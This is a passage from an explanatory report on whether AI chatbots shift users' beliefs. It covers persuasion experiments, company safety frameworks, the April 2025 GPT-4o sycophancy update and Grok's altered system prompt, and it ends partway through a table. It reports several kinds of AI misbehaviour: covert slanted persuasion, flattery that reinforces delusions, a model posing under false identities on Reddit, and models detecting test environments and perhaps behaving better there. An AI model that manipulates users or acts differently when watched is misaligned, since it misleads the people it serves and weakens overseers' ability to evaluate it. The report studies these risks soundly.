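Both versions of the chatbot in these experiments had a side to promote, so even the 8.8% isn't the rate for ordinary answers, which could be far lower.

Akbulut and colleagues did test a version with no goal except to help the participant decide, but only with simulated participants. It used manipulative tactics in 1.9% of replies, compared with 22.3% for the version with only a hidden goal. This is encouraging, and the true rate may be lower still. The language model's scores on the clear examples suggest that it wrongly flagged around 5% of the acceptable ones, so some of the 1.9% are probably false alarms. A relatively common tactic in these conversations was raising doubts about what other people or institutions say, which is sometimes good advice. For example, if a drivers' lobby has published a misleading figure about the congestion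 charge, Ruth's chatbot ought to tell her.

But a chatbot that rarely uses manipulative tactics can still change users' beliefs by slanting its answers. To measure that slant, a developer would need to compare the ordinary product with an even-handed version or the previous release, as described earlier.

This is an expensive experiment because the effect is likely to be small. On Ruth's scale, suppose that opinions have an SD of 25 points and that first and final ratings correlate at 0.8, as in the earlier example. After adjusting for the first rating, the remaining SD is 25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a slant that moves people by 1 point, each group needs about

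2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² ÷ 1² ≈ 3,500 people.

Detecting an 8-point effect takes only about 55 people. The developer would also have to repeat the experiment for every topic it cared about, and again after each update. This helps explain why published tests concentrate on models instructed to persuade, whose effects are large enough to measure with a reasonable number of people.

### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

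Several AI companies have written policies on how dangerous a model can be before it needs extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its policy in September 2025. In the current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and this could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

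Google also sets a lower alert threshold to warn it before a model reaches the main one. If a model reaches this lower threshold, staff and outside experts assess how close it is to the main threshold and decide what to do. They may add safeguards, or revise the alert threshold if they judge the model is still far from dangerous. A model that reaches the main threshold can still go on sale, but only after an internal review of the remaining risk and of a written argument that the safeguards are good enough. Those safeguards might include more safety training, monitoring and action against users' accounts. The reviewers can consider whether competitors already offer similar models with weaker protection.

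No Gemini model is known to have reached either threshold for manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief compared with people who didn't use AI, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If 35% of people switch sides after reading flip cards, an odds ratio of 3.6 means that about 66% switch after talking to the chatbot. The card doesn't give the ratio that would trigger the alert, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to it.

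The maximum also depends on which experiments a company counts. In the larger study of Gemini 3 Pro, the highest odds ratio was 4.8 (95% interval 3.7 to 6.2). It came from the finance experiments and was for people who, after talking to the version told to manipulate, put considerably more money into the fund they already preferred.

Sample size can also affect the conclusion. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more than earlier models did, but found no evidence that this made it more effective. Kowal and colleagues criticised this conclusion on grounds of sample size. They pointed out that the estimated odds of changing someone's mind had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the estimates were too uncertain for the increase to be statistically significant.

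Suppose 30 of 100 people change sides after talking to an old model, and 40 of 100 after talking to a new one. The odds ratio is about 1.6, but its 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 2.8, so the new model could be slightly less persuasive or much more persuasive. With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would be 1.3 to 1.9, and the increase would be clear. Kowal and colleagues think the most likely explanation of Google's results is that Gemini 3 Pro really was more persuasive. The estimates are too uncertain to confirm this or rule it out. If a company treats "not significant" as "no increase", a more persuasive model is more likely to pass a small test than a large one.

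The threshold also leaves out most of what could happen to Ruth, because Google classes harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, meaning that someone deliberately uses the model to do harm. That excludes a model that slants its answers by accident. After a new model's first release, Google repeats the full assessment only when a later version is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the original case for release. Google judges this partly from general performance benchmarks. A post-training update can change how persuasive a model is, as it did for GPT-4o, but the change may not show up in a coding or science benchmark.

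### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. Its original Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, treated persuasion as one of the main dangers to track. In late 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, included a test called ChangeMyView. The test compared a model's arguments with replies people had written on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. In another test, MakeMePay, one model played a con artist trying to get money from a second model.

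OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The new version covers only risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The risk must also be plausible, measurable and new, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria, but did not specify which ones it failed. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling the origin of AI content.

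In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI proposed to handle persuasion risks through the Model Spec, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also promised to keep studying how persuasive its models are.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in Fortune, collected reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, objected that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving up on a risk just as their models approached it. An anonymous safety researcher at another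 organisation found the change reasonable, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and that its harms are less clear-cut than those of a chemical weapon or a cyberattack.

Zvi Mowshowitz objected in more detail in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He suspected that persuasion had failed the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. Most harms from persuasion do look reversible, because people can change their minds back, but someone has to want to reverse them, and a sufficiently persuasive model could convince people that nothing was wrong. The most dangerous level in OpenAI's old framework described such a model, one that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Mowshowitz argued that a company should track a danger like this long before it arrives.

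The experiments so far give some support to OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion from its tracked categories. Effects of around 10 points that mostly fade within months fall far short of the harm its framework describes, and no tested model comes close to persuading almost anyone of anything. But without regular tests, nobody would know if models were getting closer, which is a reason to keep measuring. A company could keep testing persuasion without treating it as a catastrophic risk. OpenAI's framework commits it to publishing test results for each tracked category with major releases, but that commitment stopped covering persuasion when OpenAI removed it from the list.

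The replacements also deal with different problems. Investigations of misuse can find a government running fake accounts, but they aren't designed to find a chatbot whose answers have begun to favor one side on congestion charges. The Model Spec covers ordinary answers, but it is a set of rules, and a company still needs tests to learn whether its models follow them.

### What companies reported in 2026

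Google's reports contain the most specific figures on persuasion, but they have become less informative. The February card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an odds ratio. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), published in August, reports only that the model showed some ability to influence beliefs and behaviour in studies with people, and that its overall efficacy was below the alert threshold. Google adds that its tests may not reveal everything the model can do. The card also mentions that the model can detect when it is in a test environment, which makes any test of its behaviour harder to interpret.

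These results are for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which already belongs to an older generation. Google DeepMind published a separate *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced another Gemini 4 model on 10 November. The Gemini 3.7 Flash results can't replace tests of either newer model.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also covers harmful manipulation. The company groups it with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as a capability that people could use for good or ill. Like Google's threshold, this treats manipulation mainly as something that a person might do with the model.

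In February results from FAR.AI, an outside tester, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost always refused to argue for clearly harmful acts, although Google was the company with a formal threshold for manipulation. Anthropic's own 2024 persuasion study found, according to Shen and colleagues, that leading models were nearly as persuasive as people on emerging policy questions. Neither result shows how often Claude or ChatGPT shifts the views of someone who hasn't asked for an argument.

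Google plans to extend its tests to audio, video and images, and to models that can take actions for their users, according to King (2026) in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*. The company is also looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. King cautions that behaviour in these controlled studies doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

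## Do the experimental effects carry over to ordinary use?

A chatbot that slips political arguments into ordinary conversations changes its users' views far less than survey experiments might suggest. In a field experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. The gap may be much smaller when users bring up a subject because they want advice about it.

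### Reaching people and convincing them

To be persuaded, a person has to receive a message and then accept it, a distinction Chen and colleagues take from the political scientist John Zaller. An argument about the congestion charge can't sway Ruth if she only asks her chatbot for recipes, and she may reject it if she does read it. Survey experiments pay people to receive the message, so they measure only how many accept it. Campaigns spend much of their money on getting people to receive the message at all.

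Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of winning a vote with a chatbot and with an ordinary advertisement. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video were about equally persuasive on college fees for illegal immigrants. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 of those points remained after five weeks.

The researchers then asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would survive if people saw it as a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, which reduces the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one vote for every 2,000 viewings. At $50 per 1,000 viewings, each vote would cost $100.

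To find the cost of a chatbot conversation, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's social networks inviting people to talk to one. About $200 produced 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. If each conversation had the full 5-point effect, winning a vote would take 20 conversations and cost $74. Offering people a dollar to take part lowered the cost per vote to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific lowered it to $48.

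The chatbot looks cheaper here because the researchers discounted the video's effect by 99% but didn't discount the chatbot's. With the median expert's figure of 14%, a vote won by advertising would cost about $7. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the chatbot, because people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage with it than people on Prolific.

Getting enough people to talk to the chatbot is a problem whichever discount is right. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering a dollar, only 73 sent the chatbot two or more messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations and, even with the full 5-point effect, about 57,000 votes.

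A company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to recruit anyone. But its users come for help with other things, so the company would have to find a way to bring up politics.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what effect a company could have with a subtler approach.

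The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and file uploads. It ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. To get participants used to the service, the researchers paid them to use it for four weeks for tasks such as planning trips. Average trust in the service rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

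The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For 1,422 users, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's own position on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. When a conversation touched on a topic like jobs, taxes or poverty, the chatbot was to add one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted naturally. Another 1,106 users had the ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 did too, but their final survey included one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

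Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected that few Americans would have firm views on it and that many everyday subjects would lead to it. They paid all participants $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations. Still, after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then gave all three groups an economic news story and suggested conversation topics, and by the end the share had reached 60%.

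| | Effect on views (95% interval) | Change in support for $1,500 a month (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect was barely statistically significant, on a test that looked only for change in the predicted direction. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and no clear sign of one building up.

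### Why the covert effect was so small

Many people in the covert group never received the message. Being in that group raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this difference in exposure gives the effect on the people reached:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

If limited exposure were the whole explanation, these people would have moved as far as those who had the open conversation. The average across the covert group would have been 0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 SD, five times what the researchers found. Limited exposure therefore cut the effect roughly in half, and something else reduced the remaining effect to a fifth of its size.

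The most obvious possible explanation is that a passing remark is a weak argument. The sentences mentioning basic income totaled a median of 54 words in covert conversations, compared with 212 in open ones. The chatbot was especially tentative when arguing against basic income, often conceding the policy's benefits before expressing doubt.

Timing probably mattered too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation straight away, while a covert remark might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up basic income in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. The researchers did not choose these people at random, so the result is only suggestive, but it is consistent with other experiments in which the effects faded.

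People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for persuasion averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest openings, but their beliefs did not shift any more. This is weak evidence about the effect of repetition, because the two groups differed by only about one conversation. The covert group averaged 1.2 persuasive conversations in eight weeks, so the experiment can't show what daily nudges would do over a year.

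The side test on social media described earlier suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle. The secretly favourable chatbot and the balanced one left people's views 0.168 SD apart, more than twice the effect of the covert remarks on the people they reached. The comparison is loose because the topics differed, but a hidden slant can evidently influence people when they discuss a topic at length. The difference shrank to 0.10 SD after three weeks and was no longer detectable after nine.

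### The cost to the company, and the limits of the result

Covert persuasion made the product slightly less appealing. The covert group rated their chatbot 0.12 SD higher for bias and 0.13 SD higher for trying to persuade them than users of the ordinary chatbot did. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that pushed harder would have more influence but also be easier to catch. People who had the open conversation noticed the persuasion, rating it 1.55 SD higher for trying to persuade them than others rated a chat about autumn.

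However, the covert group didn't trust the chatbot detectably less, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else. The weekly payments may have kept them using it, but the experiment can't show how many, if any, would have left without the payments.

Several features of the design made persuasion easier than usual. Basic income is a fairly obscure issue with some support in both parties, and the researchers paid people to keep talking and added features that steered them towards economics. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the service, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. A company trying to change views on abortion would have had far fewer chances to do so, and users would have held firmer opinions.

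Other features of the study may have made persuasion harder. The researchers used a restrained instruction and did not train the model to persuade or give it slanted sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month, and they knew they were in a study that might expose them to persuasive information. Someone who has relied on the same chatbot for years might give its remarks more weight.

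### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

The best recent figures come from conversations with Claude. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in September, before the November elections. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives figures for polling day. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* used an earlier set of Anthropic's data. All the figures below are shares of conversations in the United States.

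| When (2026) | Subject | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Politics and public records | About 0.5% |
| Late September | Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Late September | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Late September | Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Election Day | Politics, broadly defined | About 10% |
| Election Day | Elections or voting | More than 5% |

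Much of the variation comes from differences in definition. The 5.75% includes people doing academic research on public policy or navigating government services, while the spring figure covers a much narrower category. On the service built by Velez and colleagues, about 0.7% of conversations in August and September concerned the midterms.

Most people wanted information. Free Systems found that only 3% of political conversations in the spring ended in advice or a recommendation. In September, about 2% of conversations about elections were requests for help choosing whom or what to vote for.

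A small share of conversations can still involve a large share of people. Someone who has ten conversations a week will have 80 in eight weeks. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of being about an election, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.995⁸⁰ ≈ 33%.

The true share is probably lower, because some people talk about politics repeatedly and others never do. The British survey mentioned earlier found that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot in this way. There is little comparable survey evidence for the United States. According to Free Systems, about half of American adults use chatbots, but pollsters rarely ask about political use.

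### Do survey experiments overstate the danger?

Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed in advance to pay attention.

Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in the midterms and found almost none. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that only 1.7% replied, and that 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is 170 to 340 people for every 100,000 voters contacted. If the chatbot changed the minds of one in five of these people, the campaign would gain 34 to 68 votes.

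Tadepalli also points out that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats. This is much weaker evidence about chatbots, because advertisements are a different medium and polls can be wrong for many reasons.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, but suspects that experiments understate what models can do, partly because ethical rules limit what researchers may test. In one covert study on the Reddit forum behind OpenAI's ChangeMyView test, GPT-4o posed as a trauma counsellor, among other false identities, and ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing minds. In OpenAI's test, human raters had placed its written arguments at about the 78th percentile. The difference doesn't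 show that lying made the model more persuasive, because ratings of an argument are a poor measure of how many minds it changes.

A company could also train its model to persuade, which Velez and colleagues did not do. Post-training can make a chatbot several points more persuasive in a survey experiment, but it doesn't make users bring up politics. If training doubled the effect on the people reached in the field experiment, the average effect would rise only from 0.034 to about 0.07 SD. Training might matter more if it slanted the model's answers to questions people were already asking.

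Some users do want a chatbot's opinion on politics. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how David Rand, a co-author of the 2024 conspiracy experiment, prepared to vote in a school board election. Rand gave an AI system an hour-long video of a campaign forum, asked which candidates best matched his values, and used the answer to choose. Friends who knew more about local politics agreed with his reasoning. But Rand warns that AI tends to mirror a user's biases.

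When a voter asks for advice like this, the chatbot already has her attention, and she may have no firm opinion to overcome. Velez and colleagues suspect that political questions come mainly from users who already follow politics closely, and whose views are therefore the hardest to change. That is plausible for a presidential election, but even these users may know nothing about the candidates for a local judgeship. Anthropic reports that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures than in better-known contests. We can't infer much about these cases from the effects of basic income remarks slipped into other conversations.

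Political use also rises near elections, when it matters most. The share of Claude conversations about elections or voting was about ten times higher on Election Day than in late September, although many of these users were looking for practical information. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* put election-related activity at just over 1% of use in the weeks before that year's vote. That figure included business use, so we can't use it to measure how fast political use has grown, but Anthropic says more people used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any previous American election.

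A small effect could decide a vote only if the vote was very close. Suppose a fifth of voters used a chatbot that raised support for a ballot measure by 1 point among its users, as the covert chatbot may have done for a $1,500 basic income. Support in the whole electorate would rise by 0.2 points, and the gap between yes and no would change by 0.4 points. Very few votes are close enough for that to change the result. The 1-point estimate is also too uncertain to rule out no effect, and Velez and colleagues would expect less movement on a more polarised issue.

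Finding a chance to influence the user is much less of a problem outside politics. Someone who asks which book to buy, or whether she was right to shout at her sister, has already chosen the subject and wants an answer. In the shopping experiments, where people had come to choose a book, chatbots told to sell had large effects. A sycophantic chatbot doesn't need to wait for a chance, because it can agree with whatever the user says. The small effect on views about basic income is therefore little reassurance about personal advice, shopping or delusions, especially if the harm falls on a few users, because an average would hide it.

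## Why can an effect appear only after launch?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests. Tests can miss such a problem because nobody thought to look for it, because it is rare or slow to develop, or because the product people use differs from the one the developer tested.

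### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company developed the update. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since the model's launch. For each update, staff often test many small training changes separately, then combine them into a single model. During post-training, OpenAI scores the model's answers using several reward signals, such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers.

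OpenAI's April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.63. A change that adds 20 percentage points to their share, raising it to 30%, leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.74 to 0.69. Two such changes together raise the share to 50% and put the flattering answer ahead by 0.75 to 0.70, a problem that testing either change alone would not have revealed.

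OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of test questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version and seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with people trying to misuse the model. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

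The clearest warning came from experts who tried the model by hand. Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) considers this decision the company's biggest mistake. The testers were right this time, but OpenAI's account doesn't say how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to know how much weight their doubts deserved.

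A less obvious weakness of the A/B test was that it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of ratings OpenAI had just used to train the new version. A model that had learned to win approval at the expense of accuracy would probably do well in such a test. The test's other measures, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product, also depend on what people like.

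The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, users' feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

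These accounts show that the model's behaviour changed. According to OpenAI, it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively. But the accounts don't show whether users' beliefs changed. To find out, OpenAI would have had to survey the opinions of random samples of people using the old and new versions. The experiments on sycophancy suggest that people may have become more confident in what they already thought, especially before they learned to discount the extra flattery. But nobody can work out from those experiments how much a few days of ordinary use changed anyone's beliefs.

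### Rare failures

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, which should help with a problem as widespread as this one. A rare problem is harder to catch, even when the developer knows what to look for. Suppose a chatbot encourages a delusion in 1 in 1,000 conversations. The chance that a test of 1,000 conversations misses the problem entirely is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If a problem occurs in 1 in 1,000 conversations, the developer would need to test about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If the chatbot has 100 million conversations a day after launch, about 100,000 of them will contain the problem. If the problem occurred in 1 in 100,000 conversations, the developer would need to test about 300,000 to have the same chance of seeing it.

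Developers can partly make up for small tests by forecasting. A model's answers vary, so the same message might get a harmless answer 99 times and a harmful one the hundredth time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each test message and then studied the riskiest messages. They found that each time the number of messages grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink toward zero by a constant proportion.

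Suppose the riskiest of 100 messages has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance. The base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are −3 and −2, so the logarithm has shrunk to two-thirds of its size. If it shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in messages, it will be about −1.33 for the riskiest of 10,000 messages, which is a chance of about 5%, and about −0.89 for the riskiest of 100,000, which is about 13%.

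Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 messages to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That margin is wide, but narrow enough to warn a developer of serious trouble. The method also depends on test messages that resemble what users will send and on a way to recognise a bad answer. A recipe for a poison is easy to recognise, but a change of belief may take dozens of replies, none of them clearly wrong. The researchers did not test the method on harms that build up in this way.

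### Large effects on a few people

A developer could avoid judging individual replies by measuring users' beliefs directly, but then the average may hide the problem. Suppose an update moves 1 user in 1,000 by 30 points on Ruth's scale and leaves everyone else unchanged. The average moves by 0.03 points. If ratings have an SD of 25 points, an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level requires

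2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 0.03² ≈ 11 million people

in each group. Adjusting for people's first ratings, as in the earlier examples, would reduce this to about 4 million.

Counting large changes would work better than averaging all changes. Suppose 1% of users would move by 30 points or more during the test without the update, and 1.1% would with it. Detecting that difference would take about 160,000 people in each group. No survey experiment on chatbots has been nearly that large, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could run one if enough of them agreed to report their views.

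This arithmetic shows that a developer could miss such an effect, but not that any update has had one. The suspicion that harm falls on a few people rests mainly on the simulation in which a chatbot learned to manipulate only its most gullible users, and on the logs of people who developed delusions.

Tests before launch may include few or none of the users who are most vulnerable. If 2% of users are unusually vulnerable, an experiment with 1,000 people in each group will include about 20 of them per group. Even if the researchers could identify them, the difference between the two groups of 20 would have to be at least about 22 points for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The actual number may be lower than 20, because someone having a manic episode is unlikely to sign up for a study, and researchers have ethical reasons to turn away people at risk.

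Developers can instead use difficult conversations from real life. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on self-harm and violence in which the danger is typically clear only from the conversation as a whole. GPT-6 Astra did better on them than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI's safety report for an October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists mental-health tests with adversarial simulated users. Such tests can show how a model treats someone in crisis, but not how far a real person's beliefs would move or how often such conversations happen.

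A chatbot's users, and what they use it for, can also change after the developer has designed its tests. OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o update was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. It gave no figures. The change matters because agreeing with a user about leaving a marriage can do much more harm than agreeing about holiday plans.

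### Time, memory and personalisation

Most tests finish within an hour, but people use the same chatbot for months. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who discussed personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that had no personal information about them, summaries of their earlier conversations, or a profile based on a long questionnaire.

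In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day, or 0.6 points between the first and last day, on a scale where the average score was about 4.2. Personalisation had no detectable effect on ratings of closeness, competence or usefulness. Repeated use appears to have caused these changes, so a one-day test would have missed them. A test of personalisation alone would not have identified the cause.

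On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than the group without personalisation, by 0.35 to 0.41 SD. The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off. The group whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile partly caught up over the following days.

Memory may have had a slower effect. People whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations gradually revealed more about themselves than people in the group without personalisation. In a final task, the chatbot proposed new uses for a household object, and the people whose chatbot had memory also accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but not more of its impossible ones. These results are tentative because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

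Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so Akbulut and colleagues can't rule out that answering the same questions every day caused some of the changes. They also measured attitudes to chatbots and advice, not opinions on other subjects. People who feel close to a chatbot may be easier to persuade, but the eight-week experiment on basic income provides little support for this, because the effect didn't clearly grow over time. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.060 SD among people who already trusted their chatbot and 0.021 SD among those who didn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance. So there is good evidence that people warm to a chatbot over several days, but not yet that it becomes more persuasive as they do.

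A chatbot's behaviour can also change within one long conversation. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations between ChatGPT and a simulated user with conspiratorial, delusional or pseudoscientific ideas. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often over 20 replies. But GPT-4o suggested it most around the fourth reply and less as the conversation went on, while GPT-5 suggested it increasingly often. A test that stopped after five replies would have made GPT-4o look safer. The researchers switched memory off to keep the conversations separate, so they couldn't test whether memory makes a chatbot more likely to reinforce delusions. OpenAI says memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of this happening in general.

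### Differences between the test and the product

Researchers usually test a model through an API, which lets their software send the model messages automatically. Ordinary users type into an app, where the company may add its own instructions and filters. Kirgis and colleagues compared the two, using API versions that OpenAI provides to match the models in ChatGPT. Research assistants copied each message into the app by hand and graded the replies.

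GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app. This count covers sycophancy, harmful advice, reinforcing delusions and raising the emotional stakes. GPT-4o also suggested outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app, so researchers can't correct API results by adjusting them all in the same direction. Each version had only 14 conversations, and the graders agreed only moderately, but the gap for GPT-4o is too large for careless grading to explain.

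A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, but also that its outputs mentioned being tested significantly more often than those of earlier models. Some of the drop in sycophancy could therefore appear only in tests, though nobody has shown this.

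### Changes after release

A test result can go out of date even when a model keeps its name. In October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues repeated tests that the Spiral-Bench project had run in August on the API version of GPT-5. In August, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing with the user or calming them, by about ten to one. In October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar margin. The results for GPT-4o barely changed, so a difference in how the researchers ran the tests is unlikely to explain the reversal. GPT-5's behaviour improved in this case, but the August results could have been just as misleading if it had got worse.

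A company, or someone inside it, can also change a chatbot's influence without retraining the model. On 14 May 2025, someone altered the system prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on the social network X. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change caused the off-topic replies about "white genocide" in South Africa mentioned earlier, which lasted a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

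When a user asked why, Grok replied that its creators had instructed it to address the topic, SpaceDaily reported. A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with xAI's explanation. The company said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, bypassing the normal review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, The Decoder (2025) notes. This time the company promised tighter controls and round-the-clock monitoring, and published Grok's system prompts.

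No test before Grok's release could have caught an instruction that someone added later. Users noticed the change quickly because the replies were so out of place. If it had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer. As with GPT-4o, the reports show what the chatbot wrote but not whether anyone came to believe it.

### Would better tests catch these problems?

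Better testing would partly address this problem, but some of the causes are much easier to test for than others.

| Cause | Evidence for it | What tests before launch could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tests for the behaviour | Shown by the GPT-4o update | Catch it, once someone thinks to look |
| Changes combine badly | OpenAI's likely explanation for GPT-4o | Catch it, by testing the combined model for the right behaviour |
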